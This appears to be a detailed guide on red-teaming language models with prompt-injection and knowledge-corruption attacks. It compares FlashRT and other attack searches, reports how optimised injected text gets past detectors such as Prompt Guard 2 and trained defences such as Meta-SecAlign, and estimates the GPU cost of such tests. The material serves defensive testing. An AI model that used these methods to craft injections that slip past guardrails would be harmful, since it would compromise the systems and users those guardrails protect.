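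A tester can also reduce the number of candidates that the large model has to test. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains how the filtering option in Gray Swan AI's program works. A small draft model scores all the candidates, and both models score a random sample of them. If the two models rank the sample in a similar order, the tester can safely discard more of the other candidates based on the draft model's scores. This could in principle be combined with FlashRT, which reduces the compute needed for each test. On long documents, though, the draft model also has to read the whole context, and its scores may differ more from the large model's.

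### How much each setting matters

Wang and colleagues varied FlashRT's settings on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and it succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases at every setting. It ran fastest with β at about 0.05, a quarter of the value used in the main tests, so the main results may understate the possible speed-up. However, 0.05 may not suit other datasets, because the answers in this one are short and a longer target may depend on more of the document.

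For γ, the main setting of 0.2 was about right. At 0.05, the gradients took less compute but were so inaccurate that the search needed more passes. Shorter segments generally saved time, but single-token segments made the influence scores noisy and slowed the search again. Waiting longer before drawing new segments for the gradient also helped at first, but waiting too long hurt.

They then compared the influence score with three other ways to choose which segments to recompute. One picks segments at random, another uses an embedding model to find those most similar to the target output, and the third gives the model each segment separately and measures how probable the target output becomes. Times are in seconds per case.

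| How the program chooses | ASR | Scoring | Rest of the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 98% | 0 | 716 | 716 |
| Similarity to the target output | 100% | 234 | 516 | 750 |
| Probability given each segment alone | 94% | 472 | 592 | 1,064 |
| Attention from the target output | 100% | 40 | 449 | 489 |

With the recomputed tokens chosen at random, FlashRT took about half as long as nanoGCG-OPT, so much of its advantage comes from recomputing fewer tokens, regardless of which ones. Choosing the tokens by attention cut the time by another third.

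The similarity and probability scores seem to carry useful information but take more time to calculate than they save. Wang and colleagues say that these scores are not much more informative than random ones, but by their own timings, if the scoring had taken no time, the search would have taken 28% less time with similarity than with random selection, and 17% less with probability. Attention scores take little time because the program can calculate them from the stored keys and values.

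### Other models and tasks

The next table compares the two programs on Natural Questions using other models. Each cell gives the ASR, minutes per case and memory in GB.

| Model | nanoGCG-OPT | FlashRT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 23 / 86 | 100% / 8 / 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 94% / 13 / 96 | 96% / 4 / 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% / 13 / 92 | 100% / 4 / 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 84% / 72 / 151 | 84% / 20 / 51 |
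| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 86% / 127 / 88 | 86% / 64 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | did not fit | 90% / 88 / 205 |

FlashRT was between two and four times as fast as the other program on every model both could attack. The smallest speedup was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the model trained to reason before it answers, where a search still took over an hour.

The table above omits the paper's row for a Llama 3.1 model with 13 billion parameters. The row is probably mislabeled, since Meta released Llama 3.1 only with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. FlashRT's memory use in that row is also slightly less than for the 8B model, at 29.7 GB, although 13 billion weights would take 10 GB more than 8 billion.

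Llama-3.1-70B is the strongest case for FlashRT, because neither version of nanoGCG fit on the four GPUs. At 88 minutes per case, the 50 cases took about 73 hours. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 79% to 96%. But without an exact search for comparison, nobody can tell whether the approximation missed attacks on this model or on the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, which the paper also tested. A laboratory with more GPUs could find out by running nanoGCG-OPT on the same cases.

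FlashRT was also faster in other applications. In a code-completion test, the attacker planted text at the start of 16,000 tokens of project code to make DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B write a particular harmless line. A fixed attack worked in 4% of cases, nanoGCG in 52%, and nanoGCG-OPT and FlashRT in 80% each. FlashRT took 88 minutes per case, and nanoGCG-OPT took almost five hours. Against the medical-records agent, both programs succeeded every time, FlashRT in 102 seconds and nanoGCG-OPT in 205. In the paper-review test, FlashRT got Llama-3.1-8B to write the attacker's favourable sentences about all 20 papers, in under six minutes each.

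### What nobody has tested yet

All these results come from the team that designed FlashRT, and no independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. *LongPIBench*, which appeared in August and shares an author with *FlashRT*, used GCG with its default settings and did not mention the faster method. In that benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against undefended Llama-3.1-8B on every paper and résumé, 81% of emails and 92% of code changes. Their authority spoof attack succeeded on 70% of emails and 87% of code changes. They leave improved versions of GCG to future work. Wang and colleagues have published the FlashRT code, so another group could repeat the comparison fairly easily.

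The models are open-weight, date from 2023 to 2025, and mostly have 14 billion parameters or fewer. FlashRT should transfer to newer models that use ordinary attention throughout. Some recent models replace part of the attention with layers that carry a running summary from each token to the next. In those layers, changing the planted text alters the summary for everything after it, and there is no separate entry for each token to reuse, so FlashRT would need a different approximation.

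The longest dataset averages 18,409 words, and the memory test stopped at 32K tokens, while some current models accept a million. FlashRT's savings should grow with length, since the parts it always recomputes stay the same size, but it also needs more memory and computation as the input grows. At a million tokens, the cache alone would take about 130 GB for Llama-3.1-8B, and the program would still have to run the model on the whole input after every improvement. It's also unclear whether a fixed fraction such as β = 0.2 would suit that length, because the few passages that matter to an answer may not increase in number as the document grows.

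The knowledge corruption tests assume that the retriever has already returned the false passage, so their 100% success rates measure how often the model follows the false passage once it has been retrieved. The tests also put the passage before all 100 retrieved texts, but a real retriever might rank it anywhere.

Before relying on FlashRT for a new model or a longer document, a tester can check the approximation. For example, they can save a few hundred candidates from a search, compute each loss with β = 0.2 and again with β = 1, and count how often the two results differ on whether a candidate beats the current best text. At one or two seconds per exact test, this takes minutes. If the results often differ, a higher β will make each test slower but may still shorten the search.

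## Testing a defence without fooling yourself

Tests that report only the attack success rate (ASR) can make a damaging defence look good. A defence that rejects every document, for example, has an ASR of 0% but is unusable. Phan and colleagues also measured how often the model still answered the user's question correctly. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-70B on long passages, under the attack they designed to defeat their own defence, MINE. INDIRECT-PIA uses models trained on labelled attacks to find and remove planted instructions.

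| Defence | Correct answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 98.9% |
| Sandwich | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| RAGDefender | 30.3% | 56.9% |
| MELON | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| MINE | 65.1% | 23.2% |

INDIRECT-PIA is the best defence by ASR alone and MELON is the second best, but the system almost never answered correctly with MELON. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack, which is reasonable if users mainly need answers. In a system that pays invoices, giving no answer may be much better than giving the attacker's answer, so INDIRECT-PIA could be the better choice.

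Defences work at different points in a system, so each kind needs different test cases.

| What the defence does | Example | What a fair test must include |
|---|---|---|
| Flags suspect documents | Prompt Guard 2 | Long clean documents, and attacks revised to get past the detector |
| Removes suspect passages | PISanitizer, PromptLocate | Answer quality on clean documents, including ones with legitimate instructions |
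| Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Meta-SecAlign | A search for attacks on the trained model itself |
| Answers from each retrieved text separately, then combines the answers | RobustRAG | A realistic number of planted texts, and questions that need two texts |
| Reads the model's activations for signs of poisoning | RevPRAG | True texts that contradict what the model learned in training |
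| Traces an answer to its source | TracLLM | Correct answers, and several planted texts that agree |
| Limits what the system may do, whatever the model says | CaMeL | Attacks that stay within the limits, and ordinary tasks |

### Detectors on long documents

A detector can err by flagging a clean document (a false alarm) or passing a contaminated one (a miss). Liu and colleagues measured both for nine detectors on LongPIBench, using their authority spoof attack. Each cell gives the percentage of false alarms, then of misses.

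| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43 / 3 | 35 / 0 | 43 / 21 | 23 / 19 |
| DataSentinel | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 77 / 14 | 54 / 0 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Embedding-based detector | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
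| PIShield | 0 / 34 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 4 / 62 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 73 / 5 |

Most of the detectors either flag nearly everything or miss nearly everything. Four of them gave the same verdict on every document, so their output contained no information. Known-answer detection would look perfect in a report that gave only the misses, as would the DeBERTa classifier in one that gave only the false alarms.

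Liu and colleagues conclude that existing detectors struggle to tell planted text from harmless long text, but PIShield did better than this suggests. It caught 87% of the attacks in code and 66% of those in papers, without flagging any of the 400 clean synthetic documents. It also flagged none of the clean real documents, but it missed between 18% and 74% of the attacks in real documents. A system could run PIShield alongside other defences with little disruption to its users, but relying on it for email would be unwise.

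Many detectors compute a score and flag anything above a threshold. A threshold chosen for paragraphs may not suit long documents, and a detector's error rate can differ greatly between tests. Attention Tracker flagged 23% to 43% of clean documents in LongPIBench, but it flagged every clean document when Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it on six datasets of long documents in *PISanitizer*. A tester should set the threshold on clean documents like those the system will receive, then measure the errors on a separate set.

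### Checking a document in chunks

The detector Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time. A program that cuts off the rest of a document will miss anything planted further in, so a tester should check how the program handles long inputs. The usual solution is to split the document into chunks, run the detector on each, and reject the document if any chunk is flagged.

Checking each chunk separately gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. The NarrativeQA documents average 18,409 words, or 62 chunks of 300 words. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough to reject a document. The system would then reject 1 − 0.99^62, or about 46%, of clean documents. If one document in a thousand contains planted text, about 460 clean documents would be rejected for every attack. Rejecting only 1% of clean documents would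 require a false-alarm rate of about 0.016% per chunk, or one in 6,200.

False alarms may well cluster. A detector might flag a dozen chunks of a security manual and none of a novel, and the system would then reject fewer clean documents than this calculation predicts, because the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If they cluster, a rate of 1% per chunk shows only that the system rejects between 1% and 62% of clean documents. The tester therefore has to run the whole procedure on whole clean documents, and needs hundreds of them to show that it rejects fewer than 1%.

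Liu and colleagues tried splitting their documents into chunks. For most detectors, smaller chunks led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and larger chunks did the opposite. They found no chunk size at which any detector had a good balance between the two.

Wang and colleagues tested a chunked detector against stronger, optimised attacks. They put Prompt Guard 2 in front of Llama-3.1-8B, split each document into 300-word chunks, and rejected the document if the guardrail flagged any chunk. The attacks came from FlashRT, which searched for text that would get past both the guardrail and the model.

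| Dataset | Fixed attack, no guardrail | Fixed attack, guardrail | Optimised attack, no guardrail | Optimised attack, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32% | 0% | 94% | 92% |
| NarrativeQA | 60% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| GovReport | 6% | 0% | 100% | 74% |

The guardrail stopped every fixed attack, but on MuSiQue it stopped almost none of the optimised ones. It did slow the attacker, increasing the average search time from 16 to 26 minutes on MuSiQue, from 17 to 34 on NarrativeQA, and from 9 to 38 on GovReport. The delay might deter an attacker who has to prepare thousands of documents, but not one who wants a single paper accepted.

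These results also limit how often the guardrail can have raised false alarms. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail passes every chunk, including those far from the planted text. On MuSiQue the optimised attack succeeded on 46 of 50 documents, so the guardrail can have flagged a clean chunk in at most four (leaving aside the chunk or two around the planted text). In LongPIBench, however, Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of clean documents. The documents differ, and the two research groups may have handled the 512-token limit differently. A tester therefore can't apply one paper's false-alarm rate to another system.

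### Removing the suspect passage

Some defences delete the suspect passage and let the model read the rest. PISanitizer finds it by doing the opposite of what most defences do. It gives a small model the document and tells it to do whatever the document says. It then looks at which tokens the model attends to when it writes the first token of its response. If a_k^{lh} is the attention that this first token gives to token k in head h of layer l, and each layer has H heads, the score of token k is

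s_k = max_l (1/H) Σ_h a_k^{lh}

The program averages the scores over the attention heads in each layer and keeps the highest average. It then smooths the scores, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the highest-scoring group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, in case the attacker planted several instructions.

Geng and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for the attacker, because an instruction that works well on models should also attract the attention that gets it deleted. They compared PISanitizer with other defences on six datasets, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. The next table gives answer quality on clean documents for three of the datasets (1 is perfect), the range of ASRs across all six, and the average time per clean document, including the time to generate the answer.

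| Defence | Questions (HotpotQA) | Finding a paragraph | Completing code | ASR, Combined attack | ASR, GCG | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 27–97% | 82–100% | 9.6 |
| Sandwich | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 42–98% | 92–100% | 12.4 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0–58% | 85–100% | 14.9 |
| PromptLocate | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0–5% | 0–7% | 761.2 |
| PISanitizer | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0–1% | 0–2% | 10.1 |

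PromptLocate had a low ASR, but it also deleted harmless text, because it relies on DataSentinel to decide which documents are contaminated and DataSentinel flagged every clean document in this test. The model's score for finding the right paragraph fell from 1.00 to 0.27. PromptLocate also made the system about 80 times slower, because it has to classify many segments of a long document.

PromptLocate can also delete the wrong text. In LongPIBench, DataSentinel flagged every contaminated paper, but the authority spoof attack still succeeded on 56% of them after PromptLocate had removed the text it identified as the attack. A tester should therefore record which tokens the defence removed. On average, 80% of the tokens PISanitizer deleted belonged to the attack, and it deleted 90% of the attack's tokens. It deleted less than one token on average from a clean document.

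PISanitizer's results look excellent, but the attacks on it were weaker than they seem. As Geng and colleagues describe the GCG attack, it searches for text that makes the main model obey the injected instruction, without accounting for PISanitizer. PISanitizer is therefore tested on fixed text that was not optimized to get past it.

Geng and colleagues also designed six attacks to get past PISanitizer, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time on HotpotQA. Four were handwritten. One, for example, told the model to do nothing if its task was to follow the document's instructions. The other two used gradients to reduce the attention that the planted text attracts. But even with no defence, each of these two succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the handwritten Combined attack and 96% for ordinary GCG. They report that the search had trouble making the text both effective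 and inconspicuous. This could be due to the dilemma they describe or to a poor search. A more convincing test would use restarts, more iterations, and an attacker that learns from PISanitizer's responses.

The defence also assumes that the document contains no legitimate instructions, which is often false for emails, recipes and software manuals. If a user asks what her manager wants her to do by Friday, the sentence she needs is an instruction. The six datasets contain research papers, encyclopedia articles, news, reports and code, so they don't really test this assumption. PISanitizer probably won't catch false statements either, since telling a model to follow instructions shouldn't draw its attention to statements that contain no instructions.

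Defences that keep only relevant passages, such as MINE, have different weaknesses. MINE hardly changed accuracy on short clean passages (92.2% compared with 92.5% without it) and was faster than the sandwich defence on long ones. However, it keeps only 40 pieces of a long document, which may be enough to answer a factual question but not to summarise a report. It will also tend to keep a false statement about the subject of the question, because that statement is relevant.

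### Models trained to ignore instructions

Meta-SecAlign's developers used pairs of answers to train it to prefer the one that ignores the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues tested the larger 70B version on documents cut to 16,000 tokens, with 50 cases per dataset.

| Dataset | Fixed attack | FlashRT | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 2% | 72% | 79 |
| NarrativeQA | 6% | 88% | 65 |
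| GovReport | 0% | 96% | 33 |

A tester who ran only the fixed attack would have found 4 successes in 150 cases and probably approved the model. The search found 128 but took about 147 hours on four large GPUs, which helps explain why developers publish so many defences without this kind of test.

FlashRT succeeded on 98%, 96% and 100% of cases with the 8B version, so the larger model may be somewhat more robust, at least on MuSiQue. But Wang and colleagues used longer documents and different search settings for the smaller model, which may also have affected the results.

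Extra training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In Geng and colleagues' test, Meta-SecAlign scored 0.24 on code completion, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary model, and 0.23 on questions about research papers, compared with 0.32. A fair test therefore compares the trained model with the original on the application's own tasks, with no attack present.

### Do attackers need the weights?

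FlashRT needs the model's weights, so attackers can use it against Meta-SecAlign, which anyone can download. It may be less of a threat to closed models, because few attackers have their weights.

Some evidence supports this, since the texts that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a small open model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But an attacker may not need gradients. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, TAP came close to nanoGCG on two of the three datasets using only the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues also ran AutoDAN, which needs the probability of the target output but no gradients. It succeeded on 94% of MuSiQue and NarrativeQA cases and 82% of GovReport cases, in about two to eight minutes each. *The Attacker Moves Second* also broke most of 12 published defences, many of them without gradients.

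A closed application may also contain open parts. Prompt Guard 2's weights are public, so an attacker can test thousands of texts against it on their own computer and then plant one that passes. FlashRT's search used only the guardrail's output probabilities, not its gradients.

So the reply is reasonable when someone claims that a text optimised with gradients threatens a particular closed product, but a poor reason to skip strong tests. The provider can still run the gradient-guided search, and its customers can run TAP.

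### Defences against false statements

RobustRAG (2024) has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, so one bad text can't influence how the model reads the others. This can give a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no planted text, however well written, can change the result if the attacker controls no more than a certain number of the retrieved texts.

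A simple vote shows how such a proof works. Suppose the most common answer has n_1 votes and the next has n_2. An attacker who controls m of the texts can at most turn m votes for the first answer into votes for the second. The result therefore can't change if

n_1 − n_2 > 2m

If ten texts produce seven votes for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, the right answer leads by six votes, so the result is safe against two planted texts but not three. RobustRAG itself combines keywords or token probabilities instead of whole answers, but its guarantees also depend on any one text having only a limited effect.

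Testers don't need to search for attacks that such a guarantee covers. They instead measure certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly and provably would still answer correctly with m planted texts. The main risk is choosing an m that is too small. An attacker who plants five texts for one question, as in *PoisonedRAG*, may get all five retrieved, and a guarantee for m = 1 doesn't cover that attack.

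Obscure questions are hard to defend even against one planted text. Suppose only two of the five retrieved texts are relevant and the other three produce no answer. The right answer then has at most two votes, and changing one of them to a wrong answer produces a tie, so the system can't certify the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than two relevant texts for some questions.

Answering from each text alone also requires extra model calls, and it may fail on questions that need facts from two texts. If one text names a film's director and another gives her birthplace, neither is enough to say where the film's director was born. A fair test includes such questions and reports accuracy without an attack.

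RevPRAG (2024) trains a classifier to recognise poisoned answers from the model's activations. Using it requires access to those activations, which most customers of a closed model don't have. The classifier might also learn to flag any answer that contradicts the model's training, even if the answer is true. If a company has changed its chief executive since the model was trained, a true report of the change could produce much the same activations as a planted one. The test set should therefore include true texts written after the model was trained. It should also cover several kinds of document, since PIShield, which also uses a model's internal features, did far better on code than on emails.

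TracLLM (2025) searches the context for the texts that contributed most to an answer. After a user reports a wrong answer, this helps someone find the bad text and delete it. It is less useful as an automatic defence, because correct answers also have sources and deleting those would ruin the answers, so a separate method is needed to identify suspect answers first.

Geng and colleagues tested this combination with AttnTrace, a later tracing method. When DataSentinel flagged contaminated HotpotQA documents, the Combined attack succeeded 5% of the time, but answer quality on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.40. With Prompt Guard, quality stayed at 0.59, but the attack succeeded 56% of the time. Tracing didn't make up for the detectors' errors. A fair test should also include several texts that make the same false claim, because deleting one may leave the answer unchanged.

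### Limits that the model can't override

CaMeL (2025) uses the user's request to determine which actions the system should take and how data may flow between them. Ordinary code then enforces security policies on each action, even if a planted instruction has influenced the model.

As in the earlier invoice example, such limits can block an unrequested payment but not a false total. Geng and colleagues object that policies don't apply to tasks such as question answering and summarising, and that good policies are hard to write. The tester should therefore attack the policies as well as the model. For instance, if the user asks the system to email a report to the address in a document, the attacker can change the address without changing the action. The tester should also measure how many ordinary tasks the system can still finish and how often it has to ask the user for permission.

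Bad scoring can make checks in code look better than they are. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting secrets in a developer's instructions. Most of the team works at Swept AI, a company that sells testing tools. Their attacker was a language model that talked to the system directly and revised its messages over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. Every defence that relied on the model alone broke in the long runs. The sandwich defence held until round 277, so a 25-round test would have missed its failure.

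Only a filter written in ordinary code had no recorded leaks in any of its 500-round runs. The filter blocked any response that contained pieces of the developer's instructions. The scorer counted a leak only if a response contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of those instructions. Because the filter and the scorer checked for almost the same text, a score of zero was practically guaranteed. A response that spelled a password backwards would have passed the filter, and the scorer would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions where possible, which is safer because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

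## Choosing tests for a fixed budget

Few testers have the budget to run every search on every document. To choose between methods, they need results for the same model and cases. Wang and colleagues provide these for Meta-SecAlign-8B, using 50 cases from each of three datasets. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), the average seconds per case and the average peak memory in GB. The last three rows combine FlashRT with a search that doesn't use gradients.

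| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 14% | 46% | 0% |
| Strategy search | 96% / 33 / 22 | 96% / 33 / 23 | 68% / 570 / 19 |
| TAP | 82% / 138 / 29 | 80% / 140 / 39 | 38% / 1,226 / 22 |
| AutoDAN | 94% / 142 / 22 | 94% / 221 / 24 | 82% / 461 / 20 |
| nanoGCG | 86% / 1,811 / 82 | 86% / 1,851 / 144 | 100% / 4,363 / 85 |
| nanoGCG-OPT | 98% / 1,652 / 83 | 96% / 1,034 / 147 | 100% / 1,125 / 87 |
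| FlashRT | 98% / 782 / 36 | 96% / 713 / 45 | 100% / 528 / 31 |
| Strategy search, FlashRT's losses | 96% / 22 / 29 | 98% / 23 / 36 | 64% / 333 / 27 |
| AutoDAN, FlashRT's losses | 92% / 72 / 25 | 94% / 101 / 26 | 86% / 318 / 28 |
| TAP, then FlashRT | 98% / 334 / 34 | 98% / 170 / 45 | 98% / 1,378 / 31 |

On MuSiQue, strategy search broke 48 of the 50 cases and took 33 seconds per case. FlashRT broke 49 but took 13 minutes per case, and a difference of one case is too small to show that it is more effective. FlashRT did better on GovReport, where it broke all 50 cases (95% Wilson interval 93% to 100%) in 8.8 minutes per case, while strategy search broke 34 (54% to 79%) in 9.5 minutes per case.

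### Why the order flips

The most likely reason is the length of the target output, as in the comparison of nanoGCG with TAP. A persuasive text is often enough to make a model give one of MuSiQue's short answers, but it is hard to make it give GovReport's longer ones without using the loss as a guide.

Long targets also slow strategy search, because the model under test has to write a long answer for each attempt. When Wang and colleagues instead screened most candidates by the probability of the target output, the search took 34% less time on GovReport, with the same ASR, but only 5% less on MuSiQue. FlashRT was faster on GovReport than on the other datasets, probably in part because GovReport's documents are the shortest.

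This ranking may not hold for other goals. In Yin and colleagues' tests on the same model, strategy search averaged only 10% to 26%, depending on the type of dataset. Wang and colleagues found the published version weak at producing one exact answer, so they ended every text with the same instruction to give that answer. This change may explain much of the gap. A tester whose goal is a tool call or a high rating should try each method on about ten cases before committing the budget.

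### What the combinations add

AutoDAN and strategy search can both use FlashRT's approximate loss to score candidates. The stored cache matches the candidates only if they all have the same length, so the program pads or cuts each prefix to 300 tokens. With the approximation, AutoDAN took 31% to 54% less time, and its ASR changed by at most two cases in 50. Strategy search took only 12% to 28% less time than the version that already used exact probabilities, because it spends much of its time waiting for the attacker model to generate text.

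When TAP and FlashRT are combined, TAP first rewrites the payload until the attack succeeds or TAP gets stuck. If TAP gets stuck, FlashRT tunes a prefix and suffix around the payload that made the target output most probable. The combination cut the average time on MuSiQue and NarrativeQA but raised it from 528 to 1,378 seconds on GovReport, where TAP spent 20 minutes per case and still failed on 62% of them.

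Wang and colleagues say the combination saves time because TAP gives FlashRT a better starting point. Their averages allow a rough check, assuming TAP took as long in the combination as it did alone. On MuSiQue, FlashRT added an average of 196 seconds per case, all spent on the 18% of cases that TAP failed to break. That is about 1,090 seconds for each of those cases, compared with 782 when FlashRT ran alone on every case, so the saving came from skipping the cases TAP had already broken. The same calculation gives about 150 seconds on NarrativeQA and 240 on GovReport, far below FlashRT's usual times, so the better starting point seems to have helped there.

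### The price of 50 cases

Running FlashRT on all 50 MuSiQue cases takes 10.9 hours. It is faster to run strategy search on all 50 first, which takes 27 minutes, and then run FlashRT only on the two cases that strategy search fails to break. At FlashRT's average speed, those two cases add 26 minutes, for a total of 53 minutes.

The 53-minute total is a lower bound, because the survivors are probably harder to break than average. If they took as long as TAP's survivors, the total would be 64 minutes. A case that never breaks takes longer. Testing 10,000 candidates takes 26 minutes at the speed measured on MuSiQue, and the program can restart up to five times. If each restart tests another 10,000, such a case takes at least 2.6 hours. The faster plan would still save time unless each survivor took at least 5.2 hours.

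More generally, suppose a quick method takes s seconds per case and succeeds on a share p of cases, and a slow method takes g seconds. Running the quick method first takes an average of

s + (1 − p)g

seconds per case if the survivors are no harder than average. This beats running the slow method on everything when s < pg. On GovReport, strategy search fails this condition, because 570 is more than 0.68 × 528, or 359. AutoDAN with FlashRT's losses meets it, because 318 is less than 0.86 × 528, or 454.

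EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the type of GPU in these experiments. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026, and the median advertised rate that week was $3.53. The article doesn't name either source and says the two prices aren't directly comparable. The table uses the lower price and assumes that each search needs one GPU.

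| Plan for 50 cases | MuSiQue | GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| FlashRT on all | 10.9 hours, $30 | 7.3 hours, $20 |
| Strategy search, then FlashRT on survivors | 0.9 hours, $2 | 10.3 hours, $28 |
| AutoDAN with FlashRT's losses, then FlashRT on survivors | 1.9 hours, $5 | 5.4 hours, $15 |
| TAP, then FlashRT (measured) | 4.6 hours, $13 | 19.1 hours, $52 |

The two middle rows assume that survivors take FlashRT's average time. At the advertised rate, everything costs 29% more.

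These are small sums for a company that sells a defence. Even the search on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which took 147 hours for 150 cases, would cost about $1,600 on four GPUs. A student might not be able to afford that, but could test the 8B version for less than the price of a textbook.

Rental prices change quickly, so a tester should look up the rate before setting a budget. S&P Global Energy publishes daily price assessments for four Nvidia GPU models, including the H100, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible rental. Interruptible rental should suit these searches because the program can save its best text every few minutes and continue from there if the provider takes the machine back.

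### One GPU instead of four

Lower memory use can save more money than a faster search. On NarrativeQA, FlashRT was only 1.45 times as fast as nanoGCG-OPT, but it fits on one GPU, while nanoGCG-OPT needs 147 GB of memory and therefore two GPUs. As a result, 50 cases cost $27 with FlashRT and $79 with nanoGCG-OPT.

GPU memory also affects the cost. On MuSiQue, nanoGCG-OPT used an average of 83 GB of memory, which fits on one of the 96 GB cards that Wang and colleagues used. Most H100s for rent have 80 GB, so a tester would need two and would pay $126 for 50 cases, compared with $30 for FlashRT.

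Renting four GPUs instead of one for FlashRT saves time but not money. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists a 96 GB card of another type, the RTX PRO 6000, at $3 an hour for one and $12 for four. With four GPUs, a tester can run four searches in parallel and finish the 50 MuSiQue cases in about 2.7 hours instead of 10.9, for roughly the same price. A tester who runs one search at a time on that machine pays for three extra GPUs without finishing sooner.

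The GPU-hours behind all these prices are somewhat uncertain because Wang and colleagues don't say how many of their four GPUs each search used. FlashRT fits in one GPU's memory, but if the program spread the model over all four and needed them to reach the published speed, the $30 price would rise to $119.

### Costs outside the GPU bill

TAP and strategy search also require paying for an attacker model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the attacks in both and to judge the responses in TAP, but did not report the fees. AutoDAN needed a paid model only once, when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 20 starting prefixes for it to recombine. FlashRT doesn't need a paid model.

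The published times for strategy search also include periods when the rented GPU is idle while the attacker model responds. A tester could use those periods by running several cases at once, and so finish sooner than the table suggests. Gradient search would gain less from this because it keeps the GPU busy throughout.

A tester who targets a closed model pays for all the text the model processes. A MuSiQue context of 11,214 words is about 15,000 tokens. With 120 tries per case, the limit that Hofer and colleagues set for TAP, the model processes 1.8 million tokens per case and 90 million for 50 cases. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, this costs $90, three times the GPU cost of running FlashRT on an open model.

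Engineering time probably costs more than any of this. FlashRT's code is public, but a new model may need changes to the part that recomputes the cache. Strategy search is simpler to run, but Wang and colleagues still had to adapt the published version to their goal. A day of an engineer's work will likely cost more than the whole MuSiQue test, so for a single test, a method the team already knows may be cheapest. If the team will repeat the test after every model update, setting up a better search pays off sooner.

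### One text for many questions

A tester can tune one prefix and suffix on a few questions and reuse them on the rest. Wang and colleagues tuned a shared prefix and suffix for Natural Questions in 9.8 hours, using 75 GB of memory, and raised the attack success rate from 48% to 80%.

A separate FlashRT search takes 489 seconds on this dataset, so 9.8 hours is enough for about 72 of them. The separate searches succeeded on every question, while the shared text fails on 20% of them. To match that success rate, the tester would also have to search separately for the questions on which the shared text fails, which puts the break-even point at about 90 questions.

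It also makes sense to try the fixed attack first, since it takes one query and works on 48% of the questions. The shared text then saves a search on only 32% of the questions, assuming it works wherever the fixed attack does, so it breaks even at about 226 questions. For a test of 50 or 100 cases, separate searches are stronger and take fewer queries.

The shared text is still worth its cost if the attacker can't see the rest of the context, because a separate search for each question would give that attacker too much knowledge. But it understates how weak the model is on each question, since a separate search would probably have succeeded on the questions where the shared text failed.

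Another way to reuse work is to start each search from a text that has already worked on an easier case. Wang and colleagues used this method, called self-transfer, to shorten the search on Meta-SecAlign-70B, but they don't report how much time it saved. Each search still adapts the text to its own document, so a failed search is stronger evidence of resistance than the failure of one text shared across documents. However, searches that all start from the same text may miss the same attacks.

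### A stand-in for the model or the attacker

When a model is too large or too closed for a gradient search, testers sometimes search on a smaller open model and try the resulting texts on the real target. Each text needs only one query to the target, so this is a good first test. Any text that works reveals a real weakness, but the tester learns very little if they all fail.

For example, the public contest's attacks almost always failed on recent Gemini models, but Kurakin and colleagues' swarm broke 34 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon.

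A stand-in can also make the real model look more vulnerable than it is. FlashRT reached an ASR of 98% on MuSiQue with Meta-SecAlign-8B but 72% with the 70B version, so a tester who used the 8B model as a stand-in for the 70B might have overstated the risk. The report should list an ASR measured on a stand-in under the stand-in's name.

Testers can also save money on the attacker model. Kurakin and colleagues tried open-weight models as attackers, with 150 tries per scenario. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke none. Argon broke 13% when it was used to attack itself. The best attackers also tended to score highest on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Five attackers provide only weak evidence of a link, but ExploitBench scores give testers some basis for choosing an attacker before paying for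 a full run.

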